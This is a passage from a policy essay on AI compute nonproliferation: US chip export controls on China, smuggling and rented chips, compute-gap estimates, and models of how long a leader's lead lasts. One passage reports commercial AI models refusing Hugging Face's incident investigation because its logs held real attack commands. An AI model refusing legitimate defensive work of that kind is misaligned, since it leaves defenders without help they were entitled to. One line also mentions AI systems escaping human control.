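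Usage is harder to measure. OpenRouter is an American service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. *State of AI* (2025), which it wrote with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 per cent of its weekly tokens on average over a year, and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. But people use OpenRouter because they like to switch between models, so its customers are more likely than most to try a cheap new one. The figures also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and those that run a downloaded model themselves. Tokens are a poor guide to spending or importance too, since one long automated job can use more of them than thousands of short conversations. The figures, now a year old, show that Chinese models have a real following among developers, but not what share of the market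 they hold.

Much of this use runs on American hardware. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) points out that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. American hosting firms such as Together AI and Fireworks supply the missing capacity. At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. The United States is also encouraging exports of its chips to Latin America, the Middle East and South-East Asia, where data centres can rent them out to serve Chinese models.

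Bresnick and his co-authors see this as a problem for American commercial dominance. It also matters for nonproliferation. A rule that keeps chips out of China limits how many people Chinese companies can serve from home, but once a model's weights are public, it can run wherever there are chips. While the hosts use American chips, the American government has some influence over them, which it would lose if they moved to Chinese hardware.

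### Who gains more from a shared method?

GRPO and Kimi show that laboratories with relatively few chips have invented methods that better-supplied ones wanted, so limited compute did not stop useful invention. It may even have encouraged it, although well-supplied laboratories also care about costs, and nobody knows what DeepSeek would have invented with ten times the chips. These examples only partly support the conclusion that chips matter less than people thought.

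The second half doesn't follow, because the laboratory with more chips can use the same method. As Pilz and colleagues argued about efficiency gains in general, if a method doubles everyone's effective compute, a tenfold lead stays tenfold. If the follower's method works better in larger runs, doubling its own effective compute but tripling the leader's, the lead grows to fifteenfold. If the method doubles the follower's effective compute by solving a problem the leader doesn't have, the lead shrinks to fivefold. DeepSeek's code for getting around the slow connections between its H800 chips is partly of this last kind, since the unrestricted H100 has faster connections.

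Researchers could find out which of these is typical by training models of several sizes with and without each Chinese method. Others have done this for the Transformer and found that its benefit grew with the size of the run. The new experiments would need to include much larger runs than such studies usually do. The leading laboratories could also resolve much of the uncertainty by disclosing when they first used a method like GRPO. If they had it before DeepSeek published, then DeepSeek mostly passed the method to other followers.

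Scores over time are weaker evidence but easier to get. If published methods mainly helped developers with a lot of compute, closed models should pull further ahead of open ones in the months after an important paper. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four between its two studies, while AISI's estimate of the lag on hacking fell. Both changes are hard to attribute to a particular method, because dozens of methods appear every month and compute budgets change at the same time.

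Amazon has enormous data centres and could read every paper that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had published. If chips and published methods were enough, its Ergo model should have been closer to the closed leaders than Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Ergo came out 175 days behind them, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. This is only one model, and Amazon may simply have put less effort into it.

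## Have chip export controls kept followers behind?

Moonshot came closer to the leaders than Amazon did, although Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford and Moonshot works in China, where the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips since October 2022. These restrictions are the largest test so far of the second premise, that governments can find, count and deny compute. It is a hard test because a great power has far more ways around the controls than a militia does.

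### Four years of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first rules on AI chips and the machines for making them in October 2022. BIS describes their aim as limiting China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose slower connections kept it within the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the limits, and the H800 no longer met them. DeepSeek trained V3, the best-known Chinese success under the controls, on H800s, which the first rules had allowed.

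Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and it added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal it. Some exporters took this to mean that the older rule on Chinese subsidiaries had lapsed too. BIS corrected them only in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*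 explains. The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had.

Between those two announcements, BIS had loosened the controls. Its default had been to refuse licences to send advanced chips to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's speed and more memory. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, an independent American laboratory must test the chips first, and the seller must certify that the sale won't delay American orders. China and Macau together can receive at most half as much computing power from a given product as American customers have. The US government also collects a 25 per cent tariff as the chips pass through the country. These shipments had halted by late November,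 according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

### The rule on rented chips

None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting the chips. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing over a network was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore legally use thousands of them in Malaysia, as long as someone else owned them.

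The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts large customers' remote access to chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The restriction also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media companies are exempt.

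A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers that together draw just under a megawatt.

With 760 such chips, a laboratory could repeat DeepSeek's final training run for V3 in about five months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years on the same chips. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold can't train a leading model abroad, but it could train one that would have been close to the frontier at the end of 2024. It could also run about 30 copies of Kimi K3.

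A customer might try to get round the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten places, so the rule adds up the compute in "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule probably restricts training more than use, because training one model across ten sites requires linking them, while running separate copies of a finished model does not.

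BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If smugglers move to another country, the Commerce Secretary can add it to the list, and BIS threatens import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

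The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. This changes little in practice, because the government never enforced that control and anyone stealing weights would not have applied for a licence. But the repeal leaves the policy lopsided, because a Singaporean company needs American permission to import a rack of chips, while there is no longer a dedicated control on the weights of a leading closed model that took tens of thousands of chips to produce.

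Limits on renting are harder to enforce than limits on sales. An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't see who is using them from another country, so BIS relies on suppliers and operators to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the rule still lets a Chinese company build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

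### How much got through

SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 in a cluster needs roughly 1.25 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.2 million of them, about 40 times as many as a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes. The real number of chips is probably lower because newer chips draw more power, though they also do more computation per watt.

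The firm relies partly on private sources for this total, but anyone can check some of its evidence in trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, so most of the servers must arrive through other countries. This doesn't prove smuggling, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence, because shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight chips, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips.

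Researchers disagree about whether smuggling is declining. One who spoke to Bloomberg Technology thought it had peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025 and then declined, though smugglers may just have become better at hiding it (summarised in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026). SemiAnalysis, by contrast, reports that the average price of the servers jumped in 2026, which suggests that more of them were AI servers. Either way, black-market prices suggest that chips are scarce. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. Partly effective controls would produce such prices, but so would a surge in demand with the same number of chips getting through.

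The researcher on the Bloomberg programme estimated that China's computing capacity is split roughly equally between Chinese-made chips, legally imported chips and smuggled chips. The estimate is uncertain, especially for smuggling. If it is right, American controls have failed to keep out a third of China's capacity, and another third consists of chips that the US government licensed or that arrived before the controls.

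Rented computing comes on top of that. Its size is harder to estimate, but the business was large enough to suffer visibly in November. Customers and suppliers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's research. Nvidia had already begun to require its partners to keep at least 51 per cent of their capacity for customers from outside China. SemiAnalysis also cites Korean press reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries on the new list.

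### Megaspeed

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, and *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a suspicion that it sold these customers remote access. The difference matters because sending chips to China, or to a Chinese-owned company abroad, required a licence, whereas renting them to a Chinese company was generally lawful until November 2026.

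*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the economic research firm Rhodium Group, summarises reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The department also reportedly delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing it to act. Americans may not supply organisations on the list without a licence. The department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on 23 November.

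Huang is back in charge of Nvidia, but Nanos and colleagues don't expect a return to the earlier policy, because the government has already tightened the rules and Congress is worried about smuggling.

If the reports are accurate, officials already suspected Megaspeed and had a legal tool for cutting it off, so detection was not the government's main difficulty. Officials disagreed about whether to use the tool, and the most valuable company in the chip trade had access to the people deciding. The comparison with uranium leaves out this problem, because no private company earns billions of dollars by selling weapons-grade uranium to foreign customers.

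### The compute gap

Even with these leaks, the United States has far more AI computing than China. The Bloomberg researcher estimated that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world total and China about 10 per cent, a ratio of seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one, and Rhodium's figures start from about six to one. Estimates vary partly because analysts have to decide whether to count a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia as part of China's total. On the researcher's figures, removing the smuggled third of China's capacity would widen the ratio to about ten and a half to one.

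A large gap in chips produces a smaller gap in research speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't split all their work into parallel experiments. The advantage in running finished models is closer to proportional to the gap in compute. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies.

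This is the controls' clearest success, although they didn't cause all of it. American companies had more money and started earlier, so they would probably have bought more chips than Chinese companies even without the controls.

### Did fewer chips mean worse models?

Critics of the controls point out that no Chinese laboratory had anything close to the best American systems when the first rules came out, and that four years later the lag is a matter of months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the policy is based on the assumption that chips are a permanent bottleneck, while developers can now improve models through better algorithms and more efficient use of chips. It presents DeepSeek as a laboratory that adapted to a hardware shortage.

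The objection is serious, but the record is less clear than it implies. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four between its two studies, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. DeepSeek's success with H800s is little evidence of how a laboratory would do without chips of that class.

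Defenders reply that nobody has yet tried well-enforced controls. Chinese companies have had H800s, smuggled servers, rented clusters and, for part of 2026, the prospect of licensed H200s. On this view, the small model gap is evidence only against leaky controls.

They can also cite reports from Chinese companies in November 2026. Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year and return to its previous pace in 2028. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) has postponed its next release. Even in *Global Times*, which usually stresses Chinese progress, the industry analyst Xiang Ligang told Tao that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time".

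Companies may prefer to blame Washington for delays they caused themselves, but a listed company has little to gain from telling investors that it will grow more slowly. Existing data centres have until February to comply with the November rule, so losing rented chips that they were already using can't have caused much of the Chinese companies' delay. Halted shipments, Nvidia's own limits on its partners and nervous lenders are more likely causes. American laboratories also tightened their defences against distillation that autumn, which could have slowed some of the same companies. Alibaba's cloud forecast is the clearest evidence on chips, because renting out computers doesn't depend on distilling American models.

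The argument is hard to settle because neither side can observe how good Chinese models would be if the United States had never restricted chips. A four-month lag might have been just as long without the controls, or Chinese laboratories might have caught up, in which case the controls account for the whole lag.

The formula for the falling cost of a fixed ability gives a rough idea of what is at stake. Suppose the controls halve the compute that a Chinese laboratory can put into training. It then has to wait until better methods halve the requirement, which takes

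$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln r}$$

years. If the requirement falls tenfold a year (*r* = 10), the wait is 3.6 months, and if it falls threefold, 7.6 months. Either figure is large compared with the lags that researchers have measured, so controls that had merely halved Chinese compute could explain most or all of them.

Putting Parrack's 3.5-fold gap between laboratories into the same formula gives an expected lag of 6.5 months if progress is tenfold a year and about 14 months if it is threefold. Estimates of the actual lag in general ability run from three to eight months. If progress is fast, Chinese laboratories are about as far behind as the formula predicts, and denying them more chips should hold them further back. If progress is slow, they are doing much better than their chips suggest, presumably because of distillation, published methods or good engineering, and chips matter less than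 the policy assumes. The published estimates of *r* are too uncertain to show which is right. The calculation also assumes that each laboratory devotes the same share of its chips to training, which a laboratory under pressure might not do.

Amazon's weaker showing suggests that having chips is not enough, but Moonshot might still have gained from having more of them.

### Does denial make China self-reliant?

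Huang and others argue that the controls defeat their own purpose in the long run. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to buy worse ones from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that makes Ascend AI chips. If the United States cuts off the supply, Huawei gains customers, revenue and engineers who learn to write software for its hardware. In their view, China eventually has its own chips, and the United States loses sales and influence.

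There is some evidence that this is happening. About a third of the computing capacity in China now comes from Chinese-made chips. DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for inference and some training, and Alibaba plans to train its next model on chips made in China. Chinese analysts told *Global Times* that Huawei's Ascend chips and those of a smaller rival, Cambricon, can already handle many inference tasks, and that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the switch. Volunteers have adapted vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, to run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems.

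Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. Chatham House cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in 2023 despite American controls on 5G technology. But a phone processor is much smaller than an AI chip, so the phone doesn't show that China can make AI chips in quantity. Tao reports that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, raised its monthly capacity from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) in the year to September 2026. This 10 per cent growth covers all kinds of chips, and most wafers don't become AI chips.

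Controls on finished chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but controls on chip-making machines limit how much Huawei can supply. Xiang told Tao that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Bloomberg that Chinese chips could support some inference but that training frontier models requires the most advanced processors. Sun expects the gap to widen over the next two years as American companies install newer Nvidia chips.

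The argument also assumes that Beijing would willingly depend on American chips if Washington sold them. Rhodium describes the Chinese government as trying to do without them to encourage domestic production, and expects it to continue whatever Washington does. China's long effort to build a fighter engine suggests similar persistence. Export controls can therefore speed up a programme that China would have pursued anyway, but selling chips would not end it. Nobody has measured how much faster Huawei has progressed because of the controls, since that would again require knowing what would have happened without them.

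### Two policies for 2030

Rhodium tried to estimate how much these choices matter by comparing the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese firms under different scenarios. In the first, the United States takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In the second, it enforces the limits on remote access, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

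| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

The self-reliance argument is strongest if policy determines how fast Chinese production grows. Suppose strict enforcement leads China to succeed at production, while a transactional policy keeps it dependent. The gap in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, so strict enforcement means the United States has given up years of sales without gaining a larger lead by that date. Even in this case, the most favourable to the critics, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in the years before 2030. If Chinese production grows at the same pace under either policy, strict enforcement leaves a wider gap, whether that pace is slow or fast.

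On these numbers, a government that cared only about the compute gap should choose strict enforcement. But the numbers are forecasts, and the policies have other effects. China dominates rare earth processing and could restrict exports in response to strict enforcement. Manufacturers need rare earths for many electronic and military products. A transactional policy would let American cloud companies monitor what their Chinese customers were doing and cut them off if necessary.

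The 12-fold gap also depends on better enforcement than the United States has managed so far. Rhodium thinks either policy requires closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental. It thinks the most likely course is a muddle between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House keep the government from committing to either.

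## How long does a lead last, and is that enough?

Export controls can lengthen a lead, but the best open-weight models trail the best public closed ones by only about three to eight months in general ability. The third premise of compute-based nonproliferation is that leaders will hold a capability long enough to prepare for its spread. Whether a few months is enough depends on what they have to do in that time.

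### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread an "adaptation buffer" (*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, 2025). She agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could help terrorists attack a power grid or release a pathogen, and that society isn't ready. She objects to trying to keep such capabilities from malicious people indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues also present their plan as a way to gain time, so their positions may be closer than Toner's title suggests. She concedes that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two.

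Toner calls a limit on the most powerful systems a "frontier target", and a limit on one dangerous skill, such as helping novices make smallpox, a "fixed-capability target". A fixed-capability target gets harder to enforce as the cost of that ability falls. Toner thinks an ability that at first needs a world-class cluster often needs only a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

Suppose the same thing happened with nuclear weapons, and the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and eventually have to monitor everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even with a stable bottleneck, nuclear nonproliferation took treaties, permanent inspectors, decades of diplomacy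 and sometimes military force.

If a capability will spread anyway, the value of a delay depends entirely on what defenders do with it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to put more effort into adapting to AI, alongside efforts to restrict it. Toner gives examples of defenses against hacking and pathogens, while disclaiming expertise in either field. Governments could defend against hacking by helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, paying for defensive tools built on the best models, and planning for recovery from a large attack. They could defend against pathogens by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and investing in vaccines that work against many viruses.

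These measures take very different amounts of time. A government can buy masks in months, but researchers have sought a universal flu vaccine for decades. A six-month buffer is long enough to buy masks but far too short to develop the vaccine, unless that work started well before the capability appeared.

Forecasting can therefore lengthen the buffer as much as secrecy can. If tests show six months ahead that a capability is coming, and open-weight models match it six months after it arrives, defenders have a year to prepare. In 2025, Toner judged that the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this. Open-weight models have since passed those models in general capability, so that buffer has probably run out, except where developers removed the relevant knowledge from their models.

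Toner admits that the strategy could fail. Several threats might arrive at once, or infrastructure operators might prove unable to change quickly. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Something like this happened on a small scale in August 2026, when Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 much stronger hacking abilities without training a new base model.

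The argument covers only misuse. Toner is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. She also thinks chip export controls are more realistic when they target frontier models, because training a leading model still takes a huge computing cluster.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

A leader might want to stop and prepare before going further. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long it could stop before a follower caught up. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability on an index. Zero stands for AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and one for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's capability is *F* and the follower's is *F_B*, and the follower's monthly progress is

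$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a(t) + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

The term *a(t)* is the follower's own research, which speeds up as the follower gains computing power and better models to help with the work. The other term is diffusion, the knowledge the follower picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month, so the follower learns more from the leader when it is further behind.

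In Gan's main example, *δ* is about 0.106. If the leader halted and the follower did no research of its own, diffusion would halve the gap in about 6.5 months:

$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{0.106} \approx 6.5$$

Halving the remaining gap would take another 6.5 months, and so would each halving after that. The follower would never quite catch up this way, and would have to close the rest of the gap through its own research.

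This is why a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch a halted leader. At the start, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress, and at that speed the follower would close the gap in under eight months. But diffusion shrinks along with the gap. With Gan's fitted numbers, the follower has closed about 61 per cent of the gap after six months and slowed by about 40 per cent. Its own research is growing, but not fast enough to replace what it no longer learns from the leader.

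Gan compares this with a follower that has as much compute as the leader but learns nothing from the leader. This follower also starts six months behind, but it catches up in 4.4 months because its research doesn't slow as the gap closes and it has more compute than the leader had at the same stage. Benchmark comparisons measure only the lag, and the same six-month lag can give a leader anywhere from about four months to a year of safety, depending on how the follower makes progress.

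The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose values of *δ* and *a* that reproduced them. The 81 per cent share follows from those two assumptions and nobody has measured it, so the model gives no independent evidence that followers mostly copy. The share is also sensitive to the assumptions. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speed, a twelve-month catch-up implies a diffusion share of 94 per cent if the lag is four months, and 58 per cent if the lag is eight.

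The follower in the main example is also very weak on its own, with research that matches what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce. Parrack estimated that a leading Chinese laboratory had far more, about 29 per cent of its American counterpart's compute. Gan also tried stronger followers with the same six-month lag. One whose own research matches about 18 per cent of the leader's compute catches up in 7.6 months, and one at 50 per cent catches up in six. By that comparison, a Chinese company would draw level about seven months after an American one stopped, rather than a year.

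The longer a pause lasts, the faster a follower that breaks it can catch up. Both sides keep adding chips while their models don't improve, so the follower has more compute when it resumes. In the main example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a one-year pause and to 5.7 after a two-year pause, although the gap between the models hasn't changed. This is one reason a joint pause would need inspections.

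Gan also estimates how much different changes would lengthen the leader's twelve-month lead. Halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5. Guarding methods and models therefore seems to add more time than limiting chips. But that result depends on the follower relying mostly on diffusion. Limiting chips would add relatively more time against a follower that does more of its own research.

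### Whom does withholding delay?

Gan's model has a single follower, but a capability spreads to many kinds of people, including defenders. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that keeping a model private can favour attackers. An intelligence service that wants the model can steal its weights, distil it, buy access through resellers or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital, or a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software, may have none of these options.

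Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate *λ* per year. The share of the group that has one after *t* years is then

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

In the baseline, *λ* is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 61 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders have a substitute. Publishing the model would give it to everyone, raising the share with access by 39 percentage points among adversaries and 50 among defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publication therefore helps defenders more whenever adversaries find substitutes faster, and helps adversaries more when defenders find them faster.

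The comparison changes once it includes amateurs.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Share with one after a year | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 12.6 months | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 17 months | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Almost none | Almost 100 points |

Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble to find one. Publication gives them nearly the whole benefit at once. Developers also can't recall published weights, so any lasting harm has to count against release. Commey stresses that either consideration can outweigh the advantage to defenders. For a model that helps with pathogens, they probably do. A state that wants a biological weapon can hire scientists, while the novice whom nonproliferation is meant to stop belongs in the bottom row.

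Commey compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. In the baseline, the best policy is to give selected defenders private access for 1.72 years and then publish the model with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards comes a close second, and permanent control is third. But the inputs are invented for illustration, and the best period of private access is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, permanent control was best in 18 per cent. When Commey narrowed or widened the ranges of the inputs, that share varied from 8 to 32 per cent. The ranking of policies therefore shows little about what a real laboratory should do.

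The part of the model about private access is more useful. Giving defenders a model early protects nobody until they have found the flaws, fixed them and installed the fixes. They have a real head start only if they finish before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders finish at a rate *μ* per year and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability is

$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

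where *λ_S* is the adversaries' rate. The fraction is the defenders' chance of winning a race with no deadline, and the bracket reduces it to allow for the deadline. Commey's baseline has defenders taking 4.8 months on average. The table compares them with defenders who take two years, against the same adversaries.

| Average time to deploy protection | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No deadline |
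|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 24 months | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |

The fast defenders do better with three months than the slow ones do with unlimited time. Extending the window from six months to twelve adds at most ten points in either row, while the rows differ by more than forty points at both lengths. If these rates are roughly right, spending money on faster patching would improve safety more than another six months of secrecy. The developer also doesn't fully control the deadline, because a competitor may publish an equivalent model. For hacking ability, that has recently taken six or seven months.

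The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how restrictions can slow a defender. The company first tried to investigate with commercial models, but they refused because its requests contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey treats this as one incident rather than a measure of how often it happens, and suggests providers could offer emergency access to pre-vetted responders. That would remove some of the delay without publishing anything.

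Chip controls can be more selective than withholding a model, because the United States can deny chips to a Chinese lab without denying them to an American hospital. But many of the open-weight models that defenders use, including GLM-5.2, come from Chinese labs, so slowing those labs would also slow some defenders.

### What recursive self-improvement would change

So far, a six-month lead has meant the same thing whenever it occurs, but that would change if AI began to improve itself quickly. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds something better still. Rhodium Group describes it as a spectrum. AI companies have used AI for years to write code and optimise chips. Full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people, isn't possible yet but may be near.

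In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had been drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Gan's index shows why this could make a small lead important. In the main example, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from zero to one, with about 15 months for the first half and only three for the second. Suppose a rival follows the same path some months later.

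| Rival's lag | Gap when the leader is at 0 | Gap when the leader reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% of the scale | 25% |
| 3 months | 3% | 51% |
| 6 months | 6% | 71% |

A rival one month behind at the end is further back on the index than a rival six months behind at the start. On this path, a chip control that delayed China by a few weeks could matter a great deal if the delay came at the right time. But the acceleration is an assumption, and the index is arbitrary, so a lead of a quarter of the index might be a crushing advantage or a minor one.

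If progress stays steady, the gap stays the same size, and a delay of a few weeks changes little. Rhodium Group places Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and several others on this side of the dispute. They regard recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI, so they don't see it as a reason for tighter controls. Both camps have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that want them.

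There is some reason to expect gradual gains. AI systems that do research will need computing power to test their ideas, as people do, and Parrack's estimate suggests that research speeds up much less than compute grows. The leader's gains may also speed up a follower that can distil an improved model or copy the method that produced it. However, AI already writes working software and proposes experiments, so research may need fewer people even if it needs as many chips. Nobody has yet observed a laboratory running without human researchers, so the evidence doesn't settle whether gains will be gradual.

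### When is a lead decisive?

Even a wide gap between models matters only if it changes what one country can do to another. Amodei argues that companies in democracies can safely slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reason, that China could otherwise come to dominate democracies militarily, "for example with AI-driven drones".

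Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories, electricity or trained engineers. A better model also doesn't build a drone, source its minerals or train the unit that flies it. Bauschard wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to name the capability and say whether it works outside tests and whether the other side could counter it before the next model came out.

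Drones are a poor example for Amodei's case. Their guidance needs little compute, and the scarce inputs are parts and factories, where China is already strong. A lead of months could also disappear before an army had reorganised to use it.

Hacking is a stronger example because an attack needs no factory and little reorganisation. Suppose a leader's agents could find and exploit flaws throughout a rival's military networks within weeks, but the rival's models couldn't find them for another six months. In that time, the leader could do lasting damage or use the same agents to repair its own networks. The lead would then be decisive because the leader used it before the rival caught up.

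Gan's example also shows that a temporary lead may be worth little to someone who can't use it. Suppose the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower secretly carries on. The follower overtakes after 12 months, but then has nobody to learn from and progresses slowly. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the index first, in month 39.6. The follower benefits only if it can use its better model during the more than two years it is ahead.

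A large lead can also be dangerous to its holder, because the more convinced a rival is that the lead will become decisive, the more reason it has to attack before that happens. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI projects, if it believed American companies were close to an irreversible advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same fear to lead to sabotage.

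### Spending a lead on safety

Amodei wants to use the American lead to slow down. The September essay proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

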